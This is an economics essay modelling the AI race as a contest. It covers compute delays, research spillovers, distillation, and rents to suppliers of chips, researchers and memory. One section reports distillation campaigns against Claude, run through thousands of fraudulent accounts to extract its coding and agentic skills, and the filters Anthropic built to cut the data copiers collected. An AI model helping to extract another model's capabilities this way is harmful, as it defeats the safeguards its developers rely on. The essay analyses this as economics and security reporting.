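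A year's delay to a 100-megawatt data centre costs its owner about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of the data centre's value, which is more than a doubling of the electricity price would cost. In a race, a delay can do far more damage. OpenAI's processing power has roughly quadrupled each year. At that rate, a laboratory that got every new data centre a year late would have about a quarter of the compute of a rival that got them on time. With everything else equal, it would win 30 per cent of the time under Cobb-Douglas. If it instead paid double for compute and got it on time, it would win 40 per cent of the time.

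The delay also lets each rival see what the other is building before it decides how many people to hire, as in the two-stage contest in which Arbatskaya and Mialon found lower total spending. The reason for their result appears in the second stage. By then compute is fixed, and at r = 1 each laboratory in the running example spends

0.4 · p₁ · p₂ · V

on researchers and data. The product p₁ · p₂ is largest when the race is even, so an even race means an expensive round of hiring for both. A laboratory that looks ahead takes this into account when it chooses its compute, and it spends

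0.6 · p₁ · p₂ · V · (1 + 0.4 · (its own chance − its rival's chance)).

The bracket is above 1 for the stronger laboratory, because extra compute improves its odds and also makes the race more one-sided, which lowers its later spending on staff. It is below 1 for the weaker laboratory, because extra compute would make the race closer and so more expensive.

When rival 2 pays double for compute, choosing compute first rather than all inputs at once raises rival 1's average payoff from 36.3 to 38.6 and lowers rival 2's from 15.8 to 15.0. The effect depends on the laboratories seeing each other's data centres, because rivals who cannot observe the first-stage choices in effect choose all their inputs simultaneously (*Dynamic Multiactivity Contests*, earlier version, Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2010). The stronger laboratory therefore has a reason to announce its building plans, and the weaker one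 would prefer that both sides kept theirs secret.

With equal prices the bracket is 1, so spending is the same in either order, although Arbatskaya and Mialon say spending is always lower with two stages. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) reports a related finding for contests with a single input. Linster predicted in 1993 that two equal rivals spend the same whether they move together or one after the other, and Fonseca's 2009 experiment with human subjects was consistent with this.

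Automation would weaken the two-stage effect. If AI systems do the research, labour also depends on chips, so data, with its share of 0.1, is the only input rivals can still choose late. Committing to compute first then raises rival 1's chance from 65.1 to just 66.4 per cent. But a laboratory that has fallen behind could no longer catch up within months by hiring, and would have to wait for its next data centre.

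The commitment is also weaker in practice than in the model, since a laboratory can rent short-term capacity or let other companies use chips it doesn't need. The side that is behind doesn't seem to be holding back, either. By Capital Group's estimates, Chinese technology companies roughly doubled their capital spending between 2025 and 2026, while American companies raised theirs by 86 per cent. Chinese companies may have bought early because they expected tighter restrictions. According to Hindustan Times, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies may also think the prize has grown.

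## Adding imitation, leaked know-how and distillation

So far, each laboratory in the example has competed with only the research it paid for. Real laboratories also learn from each other by reading each other's papers, hiring each other's staff, and seeing from a rival's product that something is possible. They can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The spillover rate, β, is the fraction of one laboratory's effort that also benefits its rival.

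### How copying weakens the reason to spend

The simplest way to include spillovers is to add a fraction β of the rival's composite effort to each laboratory's own. Rival 1 then competes with Z₁ + βZ₂ and rival 2 with Z₂ + βZ₁, so rival 1's odds are

p₁/p₂ = ((Z₁ + βZ₂) / (Z₂ + βZ₁))ʳ

Suppose the two are level and rival 1 raises its effort by one per cent. Its own research makes up 1/(1 + β) of what it competes with, so its total rises by 1/(1 + β) per cent. But research that leaked from rival 1 makes up β/(1 + β) of rival 2's total, which therefore rises by β/(1 + β) per cent. The odds rise by r times the difference, and so the decisiveness of the contest falls from r to

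r · (1 − β)/(1 + β)

With β = 0.5 and r = 1, this is one third. Each laboratory spends 8.3 instead of 25.

At r = 1 the formula for rival 1's chance can also take this form:

p₁ = β/(1 + β) + (1 − β)/(1 + β) · Z₁/(Z₁ + Z₂)

With β = 0.5, each laboratory is sure of a third of the prize as long as its rival does some research, and the two compete in the usual way for the remaining third. Each keeps 41.7 on average, compared with 25 when nobody can copy. But each does only a third as much research, so its effective effort, which includes half of its rival's research, is half what it would be without copying. In general, effective effort is 1 − β times its level without copying.

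Spillovers can also restore the simple solution to a contest that would otherwise be too decisive for fixed budgets. At r = 3 and β = 0.5, decisiveness at equal effort is 1, and each laboratory spends 25. An observer couldn't tell this contest from one with r = 1 and no copying by looking at spending alone.

Adding a fraction of all the rival's effort makes sense if the two laboratories discover different things. If they discover the same things in the same order, only the follower has anything to learn, and it gains a fraction β of the leader's lead. Its effective effort is then Z₂ + β(Z₁ − Z₂), which is never less than βZ₁, so the leader's odds cannot exceed (1/β)ʳ. With β = 0.5 and r = 1, the leader can win at most two thirds of the time, however much it spends. When the laboratories are level, neither has anything to copy, but half of any lead would leak, so decisiveness is r(1 − β) and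 each spends 12.5.

### Copying takes research of its own

Oddly, in both versions a laboratory that does no research still wins a third of the time. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that firms need to do their own research to understand and use other people's, an ability they called absorptive capacity. They concluded that spillovers could raise spending on R&D, because a firm that does more research also learns more from its rivals.

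A simple way to model this is to let each laboratory absorb β√(Z₁Z₂), so that what it learns depends equally on its own effort and its rival's. Decisiveness at equal effort is then r/(1 + β). At β = 0.5, each laboratory spends 16.7, two thirds of what it would spend without copying, and its effective effort is still 1. The table compares the rules at r = 1 and β = 0.5.

| What a laboratory can copy | Each of two equal laboratories spends | Leader's chance with ten times the effort | Chance for a laboratory that does no research |
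|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 90.9% | 0% |
| Half of its rival's effort | 8.3 | 63.6% | 33.3% |
| Half of the leader's lead | 12.5 | 64.5% | 33.3% |
| An amount that depends on both laboratories' effort | 16.7 | 81.8% | 0% |

Absorptive capacity weakens the damping in this formula but doesn't reverse it. Spending stays at or below 25 as long as a one per cent increase in effort raises the amount a laboratory can absorb by at most one per cent.

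Case studies collected by Epoch AI suggest that copying is quick for people who already do similar research. When DeepMind had revealed only the outline of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team built a rival within seven months. The rival scored about 80 on an accuracy measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced similar models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

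None of these copiers started from nothing, and copying hasn't replaced research. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, as we would expect if copying requires absorptive capacity, though the two companies may also be testing their own ideas. Economists have estimated that when firms with similar technology raise their R&D by 10 per cent, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. That estimate shows that spillovers matter, but it can't be used as β because it measures the effect on market value, not research effort.

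### When spillovers raise spending

Michael Spence pointed out in 1984 that spillovers weaken each firm's incentive to do research but make each discovery more useful, because several firms benefit from it. In the contest where each laboratory copies half of its rival's effort, the weaker incentive always outweighs the wider use, because effective effort falls to 1 − β.

That isn't true of every kind of competition. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin modelled two firms in 1988 that do research to cut their production costs and then compete for customers. Their formulas imply that as β rises, each firm spends less on research, but its total cost reduction grows until β reaches 0.5 because it benefits from more of its rival's work. They found that if β is above 0.5, firms that agree on their research spending do more research than firms that choose it separately. But in a contest for a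 fixed prize, an agreement would cut spending at any spillover rate, because research only changes who gets the prize.

Spillovers can also raise spending if they affect the rivals' payoffs and leave the odds alone, as they do in the model of Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*. The winner's payoff rises by a fraction β₁ of what the loser spent, and the loser's payoff rises by a fraction β₂ of what the winner spent. At r = 1, each then spends

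V / (4 − β₁ + β₂)

If only the loser gains from its rival's spending, with β₂ = 0.5, each laboratory in the example spends 22.2, because losing is less bad. If only the winner gains, with β₁ = 0.5, each spends 28.6. If both gain equally, each still spends 25, because the benefit doesn't depend on who wins. If each unit a rival spends reduces the winner's prize by one unit, as might happen when an imitator undercuts the leader's prices, each spends 20.

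The payoff version suits ideas that leak after the race is over, when the laboratory that came second can sell products based on the winner's work. Such leaks hardly change spending, but spending falls sharply when ideas leak early enough to affect who wins. The leading laboratories worry about these early leaks.

### Copying methods but not chips

When effort combines several inputs, the modeller has to decide which of them a follower can copy. A follower can copy algorithms and use a rival's outputs as data, but it can't copy chips. The spillover formulas above add a fraction of the leader's whole effort, so even a follower with no chips would benefit from the leader's chips. If copying only improves the follower's algorithms and data, the leader's odds are no longer capped at (1/β)ʳ, because the leader can always raise them by adding compute. A follower without compute can't use the methods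 it copies.

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and everything else is equal. Under Cobb-Douglas, copying that makes the follower's compute three times as effective cuts the gap to 3.3-fold and lowers the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 67 per cent. If copying also makes the follower's researchers and data three times as effective, the leader's chance falls to 57 per cent. If copying only gives the follower ten times as much data, the effect depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

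| Function | Leader's chance without copying | If the follower's compute is three times as effective | If the follower has ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES, σ = 2 | 74.2% | 65.3% | 60.6% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 79.9% | 67.3% | 76.0% |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 86.5% | 70.6% | 86.3% |
| Leontief | 90.9% | 76.9% | 90.9% |

Extra data, like extra researchers, helps only if it can replace compute. A method that gets more out of each chip helps the follower in every row, because it eases the compute bottleneck. If σ is low, a laboratory short of compute should therefore care more about copying methods than about hiring.

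The 56 per cent preference for the best American model on Arena gives a rough idea of how much copying a contest model would need to include. With a tenfold compute gap, copying alone would have to make the follower's compute 6.7 times as effective to bring the leader's chance of winning down to 56 per cent. With a threefold gap, which may describe ByteDance better, copying would have to make the follower's compute twice as effective.

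### What distillation saves

In the best-documented example of distillation, DeepSeek trained versions of Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI reports the scores below, which are from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students; MATH, a set of easier competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

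| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The training data was small, at about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH, so a multiplier taken from any one benchmark can mislead. The smaller models also lost far more performance on AIME and GPQA than on MATH, so a copy can nearly match the original on an easy test and do much worse on a hard one.

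Epoch AI's evidence across many skills is thinner. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from its larger ones, seem to have several times fewer parameters, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI combined this evidence with the sixfold saving in tokens for Olmo 3, which is an upper bound, and weakly guessed that distillation narrows a compute gap several-fold but not tenfold. The follower would still need its own trial-and-error training to reason well across many kinds of task.

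A several-fold saving may not apply to all the follower's compute. If final training runs take an eighth of R&D compute, roughly Z.ai's proportion, and distillation makes only that part three times as effective, the follower's total effective compute rises by 25 per cent. The leader then wins 78 per cent of the time instead of 80. The 67 per cent figure assumes that copying saves as much on experiments as on training. That is plausible when the follower copies a method, because it doesn't have to test the alternatives, but less so when it copies outputs.

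### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of its Claude models. It said the three companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, mainly to copy its skills in coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release during MiniMax's campaign.

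Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic made further accusations in September, covering seven laboratories. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

The number of exchanges roughly indicates how much each company could have learned. Epoch AI uses AI researcher Nathan Lambert's guess that an exchange contains about 10,000 tokens.

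| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange | Compared with the 4 billion used to distil R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.4 times |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 8.5 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 33 times |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 1,510 billion | 378 times |

On these figures, the copying that Anthropic detected can't explain much of DeepSeek's progress, but MiniMax and Alibaba could have collected enough data to improve their models noticeably. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could "meaningfully improve" a model in the later stages of training.

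The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to a Reuters report carried by Internazionale. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September. Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. After three American security agencies made similar allegations in a joint advisory on 8 September, the Chinese government called American claims "unfounded accusations" and said that distillation is common across the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

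The Chinese government is right that distillation is common. Fortune (2026) noted after the February statement that illicit copying is hard to distinguish from standard practice. Copying also does not always run from America to China. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the South China Morning Post claimed an American company, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

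Anthropic's count of exchanges is more credible than its claim that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on copying. Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service but not how much that traffic improved another company's model. It has published no logs that outsiders could use to check the count. It also has an interest in the claim about copying, because it supports export controls and argues that they would look more effective without distillation.

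### How far behind the copies are

Another way to estimate the effect of copying is to measure how long other developers take to match the leaders. Studies usually use the lag of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories with much less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability, since January 2026. In October 2025, it had found a lag of three months, or 7 points.

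Tests of hacking skills show a longer lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at 4 to 7 months for two models released in 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for models from January to September 2025. AISI warned that these results didn't show whether open models would match the large jump that the newest closed models had just made. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of 6 to 7 months for the best open model on its cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so the lag hasn't necessarily grown.

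Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did significantly worse than the newest leading models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain the gap. This is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that distilled models may do better on familiar benchmarks than in general.

The lag gives another estimate of how much copying helps. Each year, the largest training runs have grown at least fourfold and algorithmic efficiency has tripled, so the leaders' effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year. If capability tracks effective compute, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms should be about 11 months behind. If it is only 4 to 7 months behind, something has made its compute 2.3 to 4.4 times as effective as the leader's. That fits Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving.

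This is only a rough check, because the unexplained saving could include the follower's own inventions and its tuning to the benchmarks. Comparing a single pair of models suggests a bigger saving. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 after an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025 after about 6.6 × 10²⁵, eleven times as many. Half a year of ordinary algorithmic progress would account for a factor of 1.7, leaving a factor of 6.6 unexplained. But Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's training compute speculative.

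Four months is close to the shortest lag a copier could achieve. Epoch AI points out that a laboratory that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leaders would move on in the meantime. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, expects open models to stay in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep opening up more valuable tasks. It makes an exception for coding, where public code and automatic checks that a program works should keep open models close behind.

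A follower can hurt the leader without catching up, because a close and cheaper substitute reduces the value of the prize as well as the leader's chance of winning it. For example, at listed prices, one of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

### What the leader can do about it

The leader can withhold its best model from the public, or sell it only to customers it trusts. In the running example, with a tenfold compute gap, preventing a threefold gain from copying would raise the leader's chance of winning from 67 to 80 per cent. The leader would break even if withholding the model cost it 16 per cent of the prize. For a model that earned its money evenly over a year, that is slightly less than two months of sales. A longer delay would cost the leader more than copying does, unless it could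 use the model to speed up its own research in the meantime.

A cheaper option is to keep selling the model and try to block the copiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 per cent. The methods mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers, which is the most useful material for a copier. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that its filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand requests. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company also acknowledged turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

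These are the company's own figures. A 90 per cent cut may not be enough. If MiniMax collected 130 billion tokens, a tenth of that is still three times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1, while a 99 per cent cut would leave a third of what DeepSeek needed.

Copiers can also turn to another supplier. IBTimes UK relays a report in The Information, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. Nobody has verified this publicly, but a version of the example with two equal leaders and one follower that has a tenth of their compute shows the incentive. If the follower can copy either leader, each leader wins 40.2 per cent of the time. If both leaders block it, each wins 44.4 per cent of the time. If only one does, the follower copies the other, and the first gains nothing from its defence. A defence that costs less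 than the 4.2-point gain is therefore worth buying only if the other leader buys it too, which is the weakest-link problem that alliances face. Tom's Hardware reports that the major Western laboratories have pledged to work together against distillation, but that copiers also buy records of other people's conversations with the models, which no laboratory can fully control.

Secrecy about methods works differently, because equal laboratories can gain from each other's openness. Suppose two equal laboratories each copy half of the other's effort, and each can keep its methods secret at no cost. If both are open, each keeps 41.7 on average. If only one is secretive, each spends 16. The secretive one wins 60 per cent of the time and keeps 44 on average, while the other keeps 24. If both are secretive, each spends 25 and keeps 25. Each laboratory does better by being secretive whatever the other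 does, but both would do better if both stayed open. The public might prefer either outcome, because two secretive laboratories advance twice as far as two open ones but spend three times as much.

Limits on hiring reduce the know-how that leaks when researchers change jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar staff from joining a competitor, but in some other places a laboratory can pay departing staff to wait before starting a new job. If a fifth of a laboratory's researchers left each year and it paid each of them to wait six months, its research staff would cost 10 per cent more. With a researchers' share of 0.3, its effort would be 2.9 per cent more expensive and its odds against an equal rival would fall by about the same proportion. The waiting period would be worthwhile only if it reduced the rival's effort by at least as much.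 It could also put off recruits, and if every laboratory adopted it, each would lose the knowledge that new staff bring. Epoch AI notes that researchers move in both directions between laboratories with a lot of compute and those with little.

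## Adding scarce inputs: who receives the money spent on the race

Copying lets a laboratory gain from its rival's spending. Scarcity has the opposite effect, because a rival that buys more chips or hires more people can raise prices and wages for everyone else. The calculations so far have mostly held input prices fixed, as if chip makers could double their output at the same price whenever laboratories doubled their budgets. When sellers can't do that, part of the extra money goes to the owners of the scarce input through higher prices.

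### How spending splits between price and quantity

Supply elasticity, η, is the percentage rise in the quantity of an input offered when its price rises by one per cent. If η is constant and the base price is 1, sellers offer Q₀ · P^η units at price P, where Q₀ is the quantity they offer at the base price. Spending on the input is price times quantity:

E = P · Q₀ · P^η = Q₀ · P^(1+η)

The price is therefore proportional to E^(1/(1+η)). If spending doubles, the price rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1+η)) and the quantity by a factor of 2^(η/(1+η)).

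The same formula gives the owners' gain. A supply curve shows the lowest price at which someone would supply each unit. Owners would have supplied most units for less than the going price, and the difference is rent, a payment beyond what was needed to obtain the input. The lowest acceptable prices add up to a share η/(1+η) of total spending, and the remaining 1/(1+η) is rent. At η = 1, for example, the supply curve is a straight line from zero, so the average unit would have been supplied for half the going price and half of all spending is rent.

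In the running example each laboratory spends 15 on compute, or 30 between them.

| Supply elasticity η | Price when spending doubles | Quantity when spending doubles | Rent out of 30 spent on compute | Cost of supplying the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 2 | × 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.25 | × 1.74 | × 1.15 | 24 | 6 |
| 1 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | × 1.15 | × 1.74 | 6 | 24 |
| Unlimited (fixed price) | × 1 | × 2 | 0 | 30 |

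Suppose the prize doubles from 100 to 200. Each laboratory now spends 50, including 30 on compute. If η is 0, the price of compute doubles and neither laboratory gets more chips, so the chip owners collect 60 in total instead of 30. If the prices of researchers and data stay the same, each laboratory buys twice as much of both. Under Cobb-Douglas, its composite effort then rises by 32 per cent instead of 100 per cent, and its chance of winning is still one half.

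The price of compute rises less when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is higher. At σ = 2, laboratories respond to more expensive chips by hiring more researchers, and the doubled prize raises the price of compute by a factor of 1.6. At σ = 0.5, they can't easily replace chips with researchers and bid the price up by a factor of 2.3. The owners of a fixed input therefore gain more when other inputs are poor substitutes for it.

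### What the rivals lose and what society loses

The two laboratories in the basic example spend 50, half the prize, and this is a cost to them whatever the supply elasticity η is. Society loses only the resources that the race uses up. Suppose η is 1 for compute, 0.25 for researchers and 0 for data, much of which is text written long ago. Rent is then 15 of the 30 spent on compute, 12 of the 15 spent on researchers and all 5 spent on data. This rent, 32 of the 50, goes to chip owners, researchers and publishers, who can spend it on something else. The race uses up resources worth the other 18.

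A modeller has to distinguish the elasticity of an input's supply to the race from that of its total supply. The number of physicists in a country may be fixed for years, but AI laboratories can draw more of them away from hospitals or universities by offering better pay. Supply to the race is then fairly elastic, and the social cost is the research those other employers lose. An input has no social cost only if its owners had no other use for it.

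Even the 18 may not be a waste, depending on what the research is worth to people outside the race. David and Hall (2000), in *Heart of Darkness*, list racing and taking business from competitors among the reasons a company may gain more from research than the public does, which would lead companies to do too much of it. They found much more theory than evidence for this. They also cite a simulation in which overinvestment across the economy was unlikely, and suggest that competitors' projects usually produce knowledge that others can use. Where the payoffs do cause wasteful duplication, David and Hall would change the payoffs first. In the example, a smaller prize cuts spending at any η, but when η is 0 for every input, it only reduces the owners' income and saves no resources.

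### When buyers are big enough to move the price

So far each laboratory has treated the price as given, which is reasonable for a small buyer, but some buyers of AI chips are large. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia took $107.6 billion from data centres in its latest quarter, including $60.1 billion from "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud companies (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

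A big buyer has a reason to hold back. In the two-laboratory example each buys half the compute, so if one of them buys one per cent more, the price rises by 0.5/η per cent, and that laboratory pays the higher price on every chip it buys. If each laboratory expects its rival to go on buying the same number of chips whatever they cost, each spends

15 / (1 + 1/(2η))

on compute. At η = 4 this is 13.3, and at η = 1 it is 10. In the second case the price of compute falls by 18 per cent and so does the quantity. Each laboratory saves 5 and still wins half the time, at the sellers' expense.

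A big buyer may also have a reason to buy more, because this can raise its rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that a company can harm its competitors by raising their costs instead of cutting its own prices until they give up. Salop and Scheffman (1987), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, applied the idea to companies that "overbuy" an input. They concluded that such strategies are more credible than predatory pricing and can work even if the victim stays in business. In a contest, the victim does not need to leave, because any fall in its effort immediately raises the other side's odds of winning.

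Which motive is stronger depends on how the rival reacts to a higher price. Suppose the rival keeps its budget fixed and buys fewer chips. When the first laboratory raises its compute budget by one per cent, the price rises for both, so the first gets less than one per cent more compute and the rival gets less than before. The ratio of the first laboratory's compute to its rival's still rises by exactly one per cent, as it would at a fixed price. The motives to hold back and to raise the rival's costs cancel out because both laboratories pay the same price, so each spends 15 whatever η is.

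The effects of a price rise on the two rivals stop cancelling when one of them is protected from it. Suppose rival 1 has a long-term contract for its 15 units of compute at a price of 1, while rival 2 buys on the open market with a budget of 15, and η is 1. If rival 1 buys one more unit, it pays about 1 and gets extra research worth 1. The purchase also raises the market price, so rival 2 can buy fewer chips, which is worth another 0.33 to rival 1. Rival 1 should therefore buy more compute than its own research justifies.

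Some AI companies buy computing capacity at short-term prices, and others have multi-year contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid a premium for short-term capacity, while capacity under multi-year contracts cost much less. A long contract doesn't prove that a laboratory intends to hurt anyone, because a laboratory that only expects to need more chips would sign one too.

A company can keep an input from its rivals without buying it. *Exclusion and Antitrust* cites the American case against Alcoa, the aluminium producer, which in 1914 allegedly paid electric utilities to withhold power from its competitors but did not take the electricity itself. An AI company could similarly use a contract clause to stop a power station or cloud company from serving its rivals, which would cost far less than outbidding them.

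### What happened to scientists' pay

The best-known evidence on η for researchers comes from American government spending. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, observed that most R&D spending is pay, so if the number of scientists barely responds to pay, much of any new government money goes into higher wages. He tested this on survey data and found that federal R&D spending raised scientists' pay significantly, above all in fields close to defence. He concluded that estimates of how well R&D policy works could be 30 to 50 per cent too high if they ignore the effect on pay.

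Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, reports that federal R&D spending rose by 11 per cent as a fraction of national income during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. He cites Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' wages by 5 per cent.

If total spending on each profession rose by the same 11 per cent, the formula above gives an η of about 0.7 for physicists and 1.1 for aeronautical engineers, so roughly half of the extra money was rent. But the government wasn't the only employer. If it paid for half of the physicists' work and private spending didn't change, total spending on physicists rose by only 5.5 per cent. Their wages rose by more than that, which would leave no room for an increase in their number. Estimates of η over four years therefore range from about 0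 to 1.

Goolsbee's 30 to 50 per cent points to a somewhat higher elasticity. If an estimate is 50 per cent too high, the true effect is two thirds of the measured one, and a third of the extra spending went into prices. If it is 30 per cent too high, 23 per cent went into prices. These are shares of all R&D spending, so the share would be larger for pay alone. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999) claims that most of the money went into higher salaries, which doesn't fit these figures. It also reports that aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not. This makes a general boom in engineering a less likely explanation for the result.

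*Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) also found that staff received part of the subsidy, in this case a Dutch tax credit. It estimated that when the fraction of the R&D wage covered by the scheme rose by 10 per cent, the wage rose by about 2 per cent in the short run and 2.4 per cent in the long run. If higher pay had soon drawn many more people into research, the long-run effect should have been smaller than the short-run effect. But the data cover only 1997 to 2004. The study also compares companies with different credits, so it may show how firms share the credit with their staff instead of how scarce researchers are.

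Romer explains why supply might respond so slowly. When an assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, none supplied the distribution of their graduates' salaries, which made it hard for students to respond to rising pay. Universities with a fixed teaching staff had little reason to enlarge their science departments. The number of undergraduate degrees in computer science was about the same in the mid-1990s as in the early 1980s, although the personal computer and the internet had arrived in between.

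Foreigners responded much more than citizens. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 for citizens and from 4,500 to 9,000 for noncitizens. This matters for a race between countries in a way it didn't for Romer, because a researcher who moves from one rival country to the other increases one's supply of researchers and reduces the other's.

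Goolsbee and Romer wanted more research in total, which a subsidy can't produce if the number of researchers is fixed. But in a contest, a laboratory only needs more than its rival, so a subsidy can be just as useful for winning when supply is fixed. Suppose the two laboratories in the example share a fixed pool of 15 researchers, and a government doubles one laboratory's budget for them from 7.5 to 15 while the other's stays at 7.5. Pay rises by half. The subsidised laboratory gets 10 researchers, the other is left with 5, and the first wins 55 per cent of the time. It would win just as often if researchers were in unlimited supply and the subsidy had bought it 15 to the other's 7.5.

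This also fits Goolsbee's finding that government money crowds out private research, because companies without federal contracts had to pay the higher wages too.

### Pay at AI laboratories

Researchers at AI laboratories are scarce, as physicists were in the 1980s, but even more so, because few people have led a large training run and a doctorate takes four to eight years after a first degree. A single company can still grow as fast as Anthropic has by hiring from other employers, so a modeller who estimated η from one company's hiring would get a figure far too high for the industry.

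Stock, which makes up most of Anthropic's personnel costs, ties the price of researchers to the prize. If investors decide that the AI market will be twice as large and the company's shares double, its staff become much richer without anyone making a new offer. The number of staff stays the same, as in the η = 0 case.

### Chips and memory

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103 per cent on a year earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making and delivering its products, was 74.8 per cent. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 cents of every dollar of sales.

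Nvidia's growth figures suggest that the supply of chips is not fixed, although these margins make it look fixed. If Nvidia had sold the same chips as a year earlier at twice the price, its costs would have stayed the same and its profit would have nearly tripled before the extra tax. In fact its net income rose by 105 per cent, almost exactly in line with revenue, so its costs must have roughly doubled too. More expensive components may explain some of that increase, but most of it probably came from making more and better chips, which would mean that the supply of chips is quite elastic over a year.

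Nvidia's profits come mainly from its market power, which the rent formula leaves out. The formula assumes that many sellers compete and that the price equals the cost of the last unit. A dominant seller can charge well above cost, even if each chip costs the same to make however many it produces. In the Cobb-Douglas example it would have a strong reason to raise the price, because the two laboratories spend 30 on compute whatever the price. Selling half as many chips at twice the price would bring in the same revenue at half the cost. Real sellers are restrained because customers can turn to other chip designers or to their own designs.

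The rent share for compute therefore has to be estimated roughly from profits. If chips and other equipment are 80 per cent of the cost of a data centre and all of that equipment earned Nvidia's 56 per cent profit margin, about 45 per cent of the money would be profit. The laboratories in the example spend 30 on compute, so the profit would be 13.5, close to the 15 that the formula gives at η = 1. The actual figure could be lower, because other equipment earns less, or higher, because the companies that make Nvidia's chips and rent them out also earn profits. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) likewise contrasts chip companies, which have already earned substantial revenues from the boom, with the developers of AI models, whose route to profitability is still unclear.

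Memory supply seems tightest. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion and then to $390 billion over two quarters, and it attributed the latest rise mainly to multi-year contracts for memory. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia expects to use $69 billion of the total by late January 2027 and $203 billion in the following financial year. That leaves $118 billion for later, so Nvidia doesn't expect to be able to buy all the memory it needs on the spot market in 2028.

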